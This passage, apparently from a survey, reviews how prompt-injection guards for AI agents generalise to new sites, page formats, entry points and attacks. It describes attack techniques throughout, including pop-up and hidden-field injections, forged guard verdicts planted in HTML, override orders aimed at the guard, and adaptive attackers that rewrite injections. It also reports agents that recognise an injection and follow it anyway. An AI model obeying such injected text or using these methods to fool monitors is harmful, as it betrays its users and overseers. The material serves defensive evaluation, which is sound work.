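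Two of the comparison results suggest that this benchmark is easier than AgentDojo. Jia and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier on the same data and applied it to the tool outputs. Its error rates rounded to zero at two decimal places in four of the eight domains. The classifier apparently did this without seeing the user's request. If so, the test hardly measures whether an instruction fits that request. Attention Tracker missed at most 18% of the indirect injections in seven domains, with false-positive rates of 15% or less, whereas it was close to guessing on AgentDojo.

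The tests of transfer change different things:

| Test | New to the detector | Shared with its training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, other domains | Topics, agents and tools | Generator and way of planting injections | At most 1% of injections missed |
| Kale and Vishwanath, other applications | Applications, tools and tasks | Benchmark and attack templates | AUC 0.92 against clean twins |
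| Kawasaki and Lee, other datasets to AgentDojo | Source, format and attacks | Nothing by design | AUC 0.62–0.65 |

Results get worse as the test data becomes less similar to the training data, but the detectors and metrics also differ, so the table can't show how much each difference affects the results.

Jia and colleagues also ran two tests on data from other sources, which give better evidence of transfer. On the tool-use part of IHEval, a benchmark of conflicting instructions, the better version of AlignSentinel made almost no errors. On 100 examples from OpenPromptInjection, which plants instructions in standard language tasks such as classification, it missed at most 5% of the attacks, with false-positive rates of 0%, 2% and 6% on the three underlying models. Even a 2% false-positive rate per output could block many long tasks. Neither benchmark has an agent collect long tool outputs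 as it works through a task, which is the setting where Attention Tracker failed. Replayed outputs from AgentDojo would be a harder test, but Jia and colleagues didn't run AlignSentinel on them.

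## Transfer of web-page guards to unseen sites and attacks

A web page is longer and messier than AgentDojo's tool outputs. An agent may receive it as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, and an attack can be obvious in one of these and absent from another. EIA, an attack that plants form fields to collect the user's personal details, sometimes changes the HTML without changing the screenshot. Pop-up attacks are easier to detect in the screenshot than in the text, which contains little more than a heading and a request to click. In tests by Liu and colleagues, five text detectors together caught 1.4% of the pop-up texts, while GPT-4o detected the attack in 75% of the screenshots.

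A guard also has to read the same version of the page as the agent. WebAgentGuard's input leaves out scripts and HTML attributes. If the agent reads the raw HTML, an injection stored in an attribute reaches the agent but not the guard.

False alarms add up over a long page, as they do over a long task. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) tests guards on HTML pages of up to 80,000 tokens, but false alarms add up on much shorter pages too. Liu and colleagues' comments and issue reports come from 120 pages with an average of 6.7 text segments each. Their five text detectors together wrongly flag 2.48% of these segments, so they would wrongly flag about 15.5% of pages if the errors were independent.

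Attackers can place injections in many parts of a web page where harmless content also appears. A hidden form field may contain an injection or a security token, and a pop-up may be an attack or a cookie notice.

### Four kinds of "unseen"

A guard that works on its own test pages can meet something new in four ways:

- **Site:** the hotel page comes from a booking site that the training data did not include.
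- **Page format:** the guard gets plain text or a screenshot where it trained on HTML.
- **Attack method:** the injection has new wording, sits in a new place or works in a new way.
- **Agent:** a different agent visits the site. The guards below don't read the agent's reasoning, so a new agent affects their verdicts only through the pages it opens.

Most studies change several of these at once. The table also includes a fourth study, *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a guard of the same name.

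| Study | Site | Page format | Attack method | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Not separately | No | Yes | No agent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, with separate tests for type and placement | No agent |
| *WebAgentGuard* | Yes, real sites after generated ones | No | Yes | Two agents |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes | In one test | Partly | Two agents in one test, three agent models in another |

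### Training on one web attack

The detectors that Liu and colleagues tested had mostly been trained on general prompt injections, and they relied heavily on explicit instructions. PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains an injection, caught 92% of the EIA texts with explicit instructions and none of those without. One of the missed texts only states that this is the right place to enter the address. About 39% of the malicious texts in the benchmark contain no explicit instruction.

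Liu and colleagues tested whether training on web attacks would fix this. They took one attack at a time, trained a simple classifier on half of its samples and half of the benign ones, and tested it on the other halves and on the remaining attacks. The text version is a logistic regression on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. Before it was trained on injected posts from WASP, it caught none of them. Afterwards it caught 90% of them, but still none of the samples from any other attack.

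The image version uses embeddings of screenshots, and some of its training transferred to other attacks. For instance, training on EIA helped it catch attacks from WASP and from VPI-Bench, which uses pop-ups, emails and messages. With that training, it also flagged 10.8% of benign screenshots, and this rose to 20.2% when it was trained on screenshots with subtly altered product photos. The classifier transferred poorly from training attacks that gave a false-positive rate of 3% or less.

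The results show how misleading a guard's score on its training attack can be. They don't show that a larger guard trained on many attacks would fail, because these classifiers are weak and had little training data (half of WASP's texts is 42 examples). The benign samples also came from the same sources in training and testing, which probably made the false-positive rates lower than they would be on new sites.

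Rewording an attack can lower detection, much as switching to a new one can. When Liu and colleagues removed the explicit instructions from the WASP posts but kept the attacker's aim, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

### Realistic pages and held-out splits

Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at the search company Perplexity, built a benchmark of 14,719 pages based on what a real browser agent had retrieved. They anonymised the text and wrapped it in one of eight HTML templates. They then added distractors, which are harmless elements of the kinds attackers use to hide injections, such as HTML comments and hidden fields. They planted attacks in half of the pages, either by placing them in hidden elements or by having a language model rewrite a visible passage. Almost all pages have distractors, so their presence doesn't reveal which pages are malicious.

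Averaged over more than 20 detectors and settings, balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of benign pages passed) was about 90% on pages without distractors and 81% on pages with three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many detectors mistake complex pages for malicious ones. That may be true, but accuracy was no lower with twelve distractors than with three, and only 44 test pages had none, so those 44 could have been easier for some other reason.

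The researchers also trained their own guard, BrowseSafe, on the benchmark. It caught 84% of the injections in the standard test, and its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged just under 2% of benign pages. To measure transfer, they retrained it several times, leaving out one kind of data each time:

| Left out of training | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.905 |
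| Some websites | 0.935 |
| Some attack types | 0.863 |
| Some placements on the page | 0.788 |

Performance did not drop on new websites, but this test is easier than it sounds because the templates supply the HTML. A page from a new website therefore has new text but a familiar structure. The score rose to 0.935, probably because the held-out pages were easier than average.

The 12-point fall for new placements is more worrying, because an attacker can choose where to put an injection. Its size must depend on which placements were missing from training. Across all detectors, average balanced accuracy was 92% for injections in hidden form fields and about 75% for rewritten paragraphs, so a guard trained on hidden fields and tested on rewritten paragraphs faces a harder test than the reverse. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it doesn't show which increased.

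### From generated pages to real ones

WebAgentGuard was trained on synthetic web pages. GPT-5 generated 20 pages on each of 164 topics, using 230 design styles. The developers then made injected versions by inserting instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of general-purpose instructions, at random positions.

The larger version, WebAgentGuard-8B, classified 99.2% of 1,000 similar test pages correctly. It caught 98.4% of the injections and raised no false alarms on the 500 benign pages, so its false-positive rate on pages of this kind is unlikely to exceed about 0.6%.

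*WebAgentGuard* then reports three tests on outside attacks. On PopUp, which adds malicious pop-ups to popular real websites, the guard caught 90.2% of the attacks with a precision of 91.3%. Together with the published accuracy, these figures imply that it flagged about 8% of the clean pages. Clean pages contain no attacks, so these false alarms must come from the change from generated to real pages, not from new attack methods. One possible reason is that the generated benign pages contained few stray instructions, so the guard could learn to treat any such instruction as an injection.

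The other two tests, VPI-Bench and EIA, contain only attacked pages. The guard caught 87.6% and 93.7% of them.

### WARD and its outside benchmarks

Cao and Chen, the lead researchers on WARD, also led WebAgentGuard. For WARD, the researchers collected 177,585 samples from 709 web addresses and 10 simulated platforms, such as email and social media. An agent carried out tasks on the real sites, and the researchers recorded the HTML and a screenshot at each step. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote attacks with specific goals to insert into the pages for the injected samples. It also wrote harmless text, such as an ordinary pop-up or message, for the same kinds of places in many of the benign samples, so that WARD couldn't do well in training just by detecting an added box.

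Cao and colleagues kept other websites and platforms aside for their own test set, WARD-Test, and added four outside benchmarks. The last three columns below give the share of injected samples that each guard caught:

| Test set | Injected / benign samples | Entry points | WARD-2B | WebAgentGuard-8B | BrowseSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-Test | 1,500 / 1,500 | Many | 99.7% | 85.2% | 19.4% |
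| Popup | 2,682 / 2,682 | Pop-ups | 100% | 76.1% | 0% |
| EIA | 1,414 / 0 | Form fields | 100% | 84.7% | 94.8% |
| VPI-Bench | 306 / 0 | Forms, messages, email | 100% | 78.1% | 0% |
| WASP | 84 / 0 | Posts | 100% | 58.3% | 66.7% |

BrowseSafe scored zero on Popup because it takes only text as input, and these pop-ups exist only in the screenshot. On WARD-Test, it raised no false alarms on the 1,500 benign samples but missed four out of five attacks.

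WARD's perfect scores come partly from test sets that resemble its training data. The entry points it trained on include pop-ups, messages, emails and posts, although Cao and colleagues point out that the designs and wording differ. They do not list form fields among those entry points, which makes EIA the clearest test of a new one.

Training on subsets of the data supports the idea that placement matters. When Cao and colleagues trained the smaller WARD-0.8B only on real websites with added pop-ups, banners and similar elements, it caught every attack in Popup and EIA but only 76% in VPI-Bench. When they trained it only on simulated platforms, where attacks appear in messages and posts, it caught 99% in VPI-Bench but 81% in Popup and 88% in EIA. This agrees with BrowseSafe's drop on new placements.

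Some of the outside sets are also easy for current models. All six commercial models in the comparison caught every WASP attack and at least 95% of EIA attacks without special training. WARD's result is still useful because it matches them with far fewer parameters than a typical commercial model, but a perfect score on these sets can't distinguish a good guard from an excellent one.

Results on the same benchmark can differ greatly between papers. *WebAgentGuard* reports that PromptGuard 2 caught 92.8% of the EIA attacks, while Cao and colleagues report 0.9%. Differences in how the two teams prepared the HTML may explain this. WebAgentGuard-8B's detection rate on pop-ups was 90.2% in *WebAgentGuard* and 76.1% in Cao and colleagues' paper, so comparisons within one paper are safer than across papers.

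### Test sets with only injected pages

EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP include no benign pages, so they can measure only a guard's recall (the true-positive rate). A guard that flags every page would score 100% on all three. High recall on new pages could mean that the guard detects injections, or that it flags anything unfamiliar.

Test sets without benign pages can be badly misleading, as PromptArmor's results show. In Cao and colleagues' tests, it caught 99.0% of the attacks in EIA and 98.8% of those in WASP, close to WARD's results. On Popup, which has benign pages, it flagged 87.9% of the attacked pages and about 88.4% of the clean ones, the latter calculated from its published accuracy. PromptArmor reads only text and the pop-ups were only in the screenshots, so something else on the pages must have triggered it.

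Subtracting a guard's false-positive rate from its true-positive rate gives a simple score for comparing guards. A guard that flags pages at random scores zero, as does one that flags every page. On Popup, the score is about 0 points for PromptArmor, 73 for WebAgentGuard-8B and almost 100 for WARD-2B. It can't be calculated for EIA, the best test of WARD on a new entry point, so that test can't rule out indiscriminate flagging.

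A guard's false-alarm rate also depends on the benign pages used to test it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a guard, wrongly flagged 0.4% of the clean pages in Popup but 16.5% of those in WARD-Test, where benign samples can contain harmless inserted text. Some of the WARD-Test flags may be reasonable disagreements with the labels, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the inserted text and no person appears to have checked each label. Even so, a test with only plain benign pages could miss most of a guard's false alarms.

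### False alarms on WebArena

The best evidence on false alarms comes from running the guards beside agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of sites such as GitLab, Reddit and a shop. Cao and colleagues used 802 tasks and assumed that all the pages were benign, so every flag counts as a false alarm. GPT-4o judged whether the agent completed each task with and without the guard. The table shows the share of steps that each guard flagged and the resulting loss in task performance:

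| Guard | GPT-4o agent: flagged / lost | Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent: flagged / lost | Gemini 3 Flash agent: flagged / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 7.17% / 5.91% | 5.27% / 6.51% | 5.05% / 9.00% |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 13.12% / 7.88% | 11.55% / 9.76% | 13.62% / 11.47% |
| WARD-0.8B | 0.26% / 0.37% | 0.20% / 0.25% | 0.35% / 0.37% |
| WARD-2B | 0.25% / 0.25% | 0.22% / 0.38% | 0.24% / 0.37% |

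WebAgentGuard-8B had perfect precision on its own test pages, yet it flagged 13.12% of the GPT-4o agent's steps on WebArena. Its in-domain result put the plausible upper limit at 0.6%, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The agent completed more than 60 fewer tasks with this guard, compared with two fewer with WARD-2B. A developer relying on in-domain scores would also have chosen the wrong version of WebAgentGuard, because the 8B version did slightly better than the 4B version on generated pages but raised about twice as many false alarms on WebArena.

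The guards' order is nearly the same with all three agents, which suggests that the contrast doesn't depend on which agent chooses the pages.

The performance figures may understate the disruption. They appear to be shares of all tasks, including those the agent would have failed anyway, because every loss on the Wikipedia tasks is a multiple of one in 23, whichever agent ran. The GPT-4o agent took about 9.5 steps per task. If WebAgentGuard-8B's false alarms were independent, about 74% of tasks would have at least one. The loss could still be only 7.88% if the false alarms clustered in a few tasks, the agent could continue after some of them, or it was already failing most of its tasks. In the last case, the guard could make a more capable agent fail more tasks.

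The developers of WARD ran this comparison, and an independent team might have configured the older guard differently. But Cao and Chen know WebAgentGuard well because they led its development, and its own paper supports the result, reporting false alarms on real pages in PopUp. *WebAgentGuard* also tested WebAgentGuard-8B on two parts of WebArena, Shopping and Map, and found a slight loss of performance. Letting the user approve a flagged page once so that the task could continue recovered part of that loss. In the later test with the GPT-4o agent, these two areas had the smallest losses, at 5.7% and 3.9%, compared with 16.3% on Reddit.

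WARD's low false-alarm rate on WebArena is harder to generalise to the open web because the test covers only a handful of sites. WARD-2B flagged about 1.3% of the benign half of WARD-Test, five times its rate on WebArena. An agent reading 50 pages as difficult as those would have a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors.

### Attacks on the guard itself

An attacker can also write text aimed at the guard itself. In WebAgentGuard's own tests, the guard still caught at least 90% of attacks when they included an order to ignore previous instructions and return a negative verdict. This robustness did not carry over to a forged verdict written in the guard's output format. When Cao and colleagues planted one in the HTML, WebAgentGuard-8B's detection rate on EIA fell from 84.7% to 26.8%.

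WARD received extra training on nine plain sentences aimed at the guard, such as a claim that the page is benign. It then caught every attack that used a forged verdict in the format of WARD's own answers, although it had not seen such forgeries in training. Without the extra training, WARD-0.8B caught only 35.2% of these attacks on EIA. The training therefore transferred from one way of attacking a guard to another, but the tests contain only injected pages, so they don't show whether WARD would now flag a harmless page with text claiming it is safe.

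WARD's last stage of training used an attacker that rewrites its injections after each failure. When the same kind of attacker had ten tries per sample on new sites, it got past WARD-2B on 3.1% of samples, compared with 21.9% before that stage. This attacker used the same model and method as in training, so Cao and colleagues also ran PIArena's adaptive attack, which uses GPT-5.1 and plain documents without screenshots. That attack's average success rate was 3.1% against WARD-2B and 92.1% against PromptGuard. This looks like strong transfer to a new page format, but the published results cover only attacked documents, and a guard can get a low rate on these datasets by rejecting harmless text as well, as Attention Tracker did.

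One of the attacks that got past WARD contained no instructions. A user had asked for the first ten used bicycles under €200 on a classified-ads site in Berlin, and the attacker added a "Smart Search" box with ten invented listings in the exact format the user wanted. A similar attack on the hotel page would add a box supposedly listing the cheapest rooms. Cao and colleagues note that a guard strict enough to catch this would probably also flag many genuine recommendation boxes on websites.

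## Whether scenario results hold when the attack, the entry point or the environment changes

A scenario suite can become another static benchmark. AgentDojo reuses the same tasks, attacker goals and attack templates in every test, and anyone can download them. A developer who tunes a guardrail until it does well on AgentDojo may have fitted it only to AgentDojo. Kale and Vishwanath's word-count filter illustrates how this could happen, because it did well in new applications as long as the attack template stayed the same.

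The studies below change one part of a scenario, either the attack, the entry point or the environment, to see whether the results hold. Most of them test agents without a guardrail, so they are better evidence about scenarios than about any particular guardrail.

### Injections from live websites

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended BrowseSafe into BrowseSafe++, a set of 38,675 page pairs, each with an attacked page and a clean version that differs only in the injection. Both pages come as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, with a user task and its expected answer. In 32,187 pairs, a deployed browser agent came across the injection on a live website between September 2025 and September 2026. The other 6,488 pairs reuse injections from BrowseSafe. The injections have their original wording, but a language model rewrote the surrounding pages to remove private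 information.

The set probably makes detection look easier than it is. A page became a candidate only if the agent's own classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then voted twice each on whether the page contained a real injection, and they accepted about 5% of the candidates. The benchmark therefore excludes any injection too subtle for these checks to catch. One of the three voters, GPT-5.5, is also one of the detectors tested.

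Zhang and colleagues gave sixteen models BrowseSafe's detection prompt. They also trained two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, on 29,500 of the pairs and called both BrowseSafe-Guard. Each cell in the table gives the share of injections caught, then the false-positive rate, on the other 9,175 pairs. The share caught is calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
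|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (text) | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest F1 of the prompted models in all three formats, but it wrongly flags about one clean page in seven. Opus 5.5 raises far fewer false alarms but misses at least a fifth of the injections.

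The trained text detector is clearly the best on HTML. If errors were independent, its false-positive rate on Markdown would give a ten-page task a 54% chance of at least one false alarm (81% for Astra). A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate to about 1% in all three formats, but the detector then catches 97% of injections in HTML and only about 84% in the other two. The screenshot detector catches 93% with a false-positive rate of 6.1%.

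This comparison favours the trained detectors, because the test pairs are in-domain for them, while the other models were given only a prompt.

BrowseSafe++ also records when each injection appeared, which allows a harder test: training a guard on older injections and testing it on newer ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted the injections by attack type, position on the page and attacker's goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026, so a benchmark built at the end of 2025 would lack 133 of them, or 22%. Some of these may be rare rather than new, since a larger sample turns up more rare combinations even if attackers change nothing. But the mix of attacks also changed, with the most common type rising from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. The detection scores above pool all dates, so they don't show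 how well a guard trained on injections from 2025 would detect those from 2026.

### Models that recognise an injection and still follow it

Fifteen of the models also acted as agents and carried out the user's task on the attacked page. In 11,035 cases, a model at least partly followed the injection. The same model flagged the page as an attack in 74% of these cases when Zhang and colleagues asked it separately.

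That share is close to what we would expect if recognising an injection made a model no less likely to follow it. On average, the fifteen models flagged about 78% of all attacked pages in Markdown, the format used for this comparison. If recognition protected them, they should have flagged a much smaller share of the injections they followed. The comparison is rough because some models account for many more of the 11,035 cases than others.

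Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and Opus 5.5 did so on 15.8%. GPT-5.5 and Astra were below 2%. These rates depend on a broad definition of following, since the judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction. The agent was also told to finish every step without asking for confirmation.

A model that scores well on detection may therefore still be unsafe as an agent. The result also gives some support for using separate guardrails. A second copy of Sonnet 5, asked only whether a page contains an injection, could stop many attacks that the first copy would follow, but it would also flag about 21% of clean pages in Markdown.

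### Attacks that change after each failure

Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against seven agents on 1,024 of the tasks, in a sandbox with the tools, files, messages and invented private data that the tasks needed. They began with the original injection. If it failed, an automated attacker revised it based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts per task.

| Agent's model | Original injection succeeds | At least one attempt succeeds |
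|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The headline result of 78.79% is the average of the last column, which gives the share of tasks in which an attacker succeeded within 64 attempts against an agent without a guardrail. A single attempt succeeds much less often, and the figure does not measure how often attacks get past a detector.

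The two columns also rank the agents differently. Kimi K2 is close to the safest against the original injections and the least safe against revised ones. Of the 21 pairs of agents, seven change order and two are tied in the first column. But the first column depends on very few successful attacks (six tasks for Kimi K2), so its order is partly due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard screening each page. When the guard flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page and continued the task.

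| Measure | No guardrail | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| User's task done, clean page | 97.85% | 91.21% |

With the original injections, the guard blocks 94.5% of the attacked pages, and only 14 of 1,024 attacks succeed. It prevents 66% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but this share falls to 24% when the attacker has up to eight attempts and 10% with up to 64. Testing only the original injections would therefore badly understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

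Of the 862 successful attacks on the guarded agent, 848 got past the detector. In the other 14, the guard blocked the page but the attack still succeeded, in some cases because its aim was to disrupt the task. Successful attacks that changed something in the sandbox would also have been hard for a user to notice, because the agent still completed the user's task in 182 of 194 cases.

*MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, also lets an automated attacker revise its injections. Its tests cover four web applications, ten attacker goals, three models and two agent programs. The paper reports 44 successful attacks, but adding up its results shows that these are successful runs, some of which repeat the same goal. The attacker achieved its goal in 44 of 100 runs and at least diverted the agent in 71. A suite that tests each site separately would miss three of the 44, because they began in one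 application and did their damage in another. One of these began on a classified-ads site and deleted part of a company database.

Syros and colleagues also compared their attacks with the fixed templates from WASP. Across 30 runs on three applications, their attacks succeeded 87% of the time and the templates 20%. The comparison favours their system because they chose goals it had already achieved at least once, but the gap is in the same direction as in BrowseSafe++.

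### The same injection in another place

An attacker can also put the same injection text in a different place. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tests an identical injection in two places: a tool's output and the tool's description, which the model receives before it chooses a tool. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the success check stay the same. The experiment covers 13 models and AgentDojo's four application areas.

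Moving the injection between tool outputs and tool descriptions reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, or 45%. About half would reverse if the two rankings were unrelated. Kendall's τ is about 0.10, so the ranking for tool outputs barely predicts the ranking for tool descriptions. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Some of the reversals are probably chance, because some models have similar scores and the smallest samples have 25 runs, but chance can't explain differences as large as those for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1.

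For most models, testing only tool outputs introduces little absolute error. The higher of a model's two attack success rates exceeds its tool-output rate by a median of 1.4 points. The mean difference is 9.1 points because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for most of the gap. Those two are also the only models with attack success rates below 10% on tool outputs, so a buyer who relied on that test to choose a safe model would have picked one of them.

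A tester can partly predict which entry point is worse for a given model from results in other application areas. In 40 of 52 cases, the entry point that was worse in three application areas was also worse in the fourth.

Defences depend on the entry point as well. These results are for three models on banking tasks:

| Defence | Attack succeeds, tool output | Attack succeeds, tool description | User's task done, no attack |
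|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Mark tool outputs with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Withhold tools the task doesn't seem to need | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

None of these is a detector, but a detector that screens only tool outputs would have the same gap because it never receives the tool descriptions. How much this gap matters depends on whether the attacker can edit a tool's description, as the supplier of a third-party tool can and a stranger who writes a hotel review can't. The study covers only these two entry points and one main type of injection.

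*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more entry points, although its agents work on a command line instead of in a browser. It has 40 tasks and 56 attack scenarios, with injections in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. In 26,220 attacked runs without a defence, the attack success rate averaged 19.6% across 19 models. The main results pool the entry points, so they don't show whether the reversals between tool outputs and descriptions also occur here.

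INFUSE tests two guard models built to moderate chats, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, on a selection of tasks and attacks where the agents were most vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence and about 44% with either guard. On the same selection, explicit instructions in the prompt to resist injections lowered the rate to 14.3%, and delimiters around each piece of content lowered it to 25.7%.

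Delimiters thus prevented more than half of the successful attacks in INFUSE, but hardly any in the banking tests, even when the injection was in a tool output. The models, tasks and exact delimiters differ, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters. A defence that works in one suite may therefore do very little in another.

### The same scenarios in another environment

Scores can change even when two testers agree on the scenario. In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues), in which each institute built its own environment for the same 12 scenarios. The scenarios are office, customer-service and web tasks in which an agent has to handle private data properly, with no attacker involved. Both institutes tested the same three models with the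 same scoring criteria and ran each scenario ten times per model.

The table covers the six scenarios that Singapore designed. Each cell gives the result in Singapore's environment, followed by the result in Korea's:

| Model | Runs with no task errors | Runs with no data-handling errors | Runs with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% / 41.7% | 51.7% / 56.7% | 16.7% / 15.0% |
| B | 58.3% / 35.0% | 100% / 98.3% | 58.3% / 35.0% |
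| C | 50.0% / 43.3% | 55.0% / 47.5% | 23.3% / 26.7% |

Model B handles data most safely in both environments. It ranks first at doing the task correctly in Singapore's environment but last in Korea's. The drop from 35 to 21 successful runs out of 60 is larger than chance would usually produce.

The scoring is unlikely to explain the difference. Both institutes used the same language model as the judge, and in samples that people checked, its verdicts matched theirs on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for Korea's. The environments differed in their tool servers, how the agent talked to the user and the limit on run length. A language model also played the user, and it sometimes invented booking details or began acting as the assistant. On the six Korean scenarios, the institutes also scored different sets of runs, because Singapore excluded 17 that hit the limit and Korea excluded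 none.

The joint test had no attacker or guardrail, so it can't show how much an attack success rate would vary. But rebuilding the environment changed one result by 23 points, which is more than the difference between many guardrails. This is another reason to be wary of comparing guardrails across papers.

Changing only the harness, the program around the model, can also have a large effect. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in a simple harness and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same models and tasks. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Part of this drop would occur in any repeat, because the replay included only attacks that had worked once, and some of those would have succeeded by chance. The share that succeeded again ranged from 9% to 36% across models and did not follow the order of their original success rates.

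### Scenarios that nobody has practised on

The AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition run by the cloud company Lambda and UC Berkeley, replaced all of its scenarios for the final round. Each of 22 teams entered an attacking agent and a defending agent, and all the agents used the same open model. The public round had 10 scenarios, and the final round had 21 that the teams had not seen.

According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, one team fell at least 13 places between the rounds and another rose at least 13. The team that fell had built an attacker that tried to recognise the scenario and then used a specialised attack, while the team that rose had taken a more general approach. Two teams are too few to establish a rule, but this result would be expected if the team that fell had fitted its attacker to the public scenarios. A guardrail tuned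 on a public suite could fail in the same way.

Lambda sorted the final round's 1,433 winning attacks into ten groups by form. Four groups contain 664 of the attacks (46%). The attacks in each of these groups worked in several scenarios, in domains as different as expense approval and industrial ordering. Together, the four groups cover 14 of the 21 scenarios. Each of the other six groups is concentrated in a single scenario.

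The number of scenarios is therefore a poor measure of how much a suite covers. Adding bank and hospital scenarios to a suite of shopping scenarios adds little if the attacks keep the same form. In one email-sorting scenario, attacks from three groups succeeded, and a tester who tried only one form would have missed the other two. About 9% of the successful attacks had a nearly identical version that failed, so one attempt per scenario is a noisy measure of whether a defence holds.

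AgentBeats resembles web browsing less than most of the tests described here. Its defenders read a text and returned a structured decision, such as whether to approve a request, and they remembered nothing between rounds. Its results are therefore better evidence of how attacks carry over between domains than of how often they would succeed against a web agent.

### Fresh scenarios and comparable results

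Evaluators can refresh the scenarios, keep some private, or run adaptive attacks, but each approach makes it harder to compare results over time or between guardrails.

Testers can still compare guardrails after refreshing an attack suite, as long as they rerun an older guardrail on the new version. Suppose guardrail X prevents 80% of otherwise successful attacks in a spring suite, and guardrail Y prevents 70% in a refreshed autumn suite. Y may be worse, or the autumn attacks may be harder. If X prevents 60% when rerun on the autumn suite, Y is better on the new attacks.

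The rerun requires the old agent as well as the old guardrail, but developers retire hosted models. INFUSE has no attack-free results for Claude 3 Haiku because the model's developer retired it before Nguyen and colleagues could run those tests. Testers can avoid this problem by using an open model and keeping a copy.

Private scenarios make it harder to tune a guardrail to the test, but outsiders can't check them. Readers can question AgentDyn's label for the friend who sends her password only because the benchmark is public. Keeping scenarios private also helps less as a developer submits more versions of a guardrail, because the developer will tend to keep the version that happens to suit the hidden scenarios. Limiting the number of submissions slows this, and publishing a few sample scenarios with their labels would let outsiders judge the quality of the rest.

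Adaptive runs come closest to what a determined attacker would do, but they are the hardest to compare because each guardrail faces different attacks. The result also depends on the attacker's skill and number of attempts. Attacks on the agent with BrowseSafe-Guard succeeded in 60% of tasks when the attacker had eight attempts and in 84% when it had 64. An adaptive result is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, the model that wrote the attacks and the result for the same agent without the guardrail. Zhang and colleagues give all three. Reporting adaptive results in a separate column leaves the fixed suite unchanged, so it can still be used to detect small changes between versions.

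Replaying successful attacks on other guardrails takes far less compute than a new search, but it gives those guardrails an advantage. The search selected the attacks for their success against one guardrail, so another may look stronger only because nobody has searched for its weaknesses.
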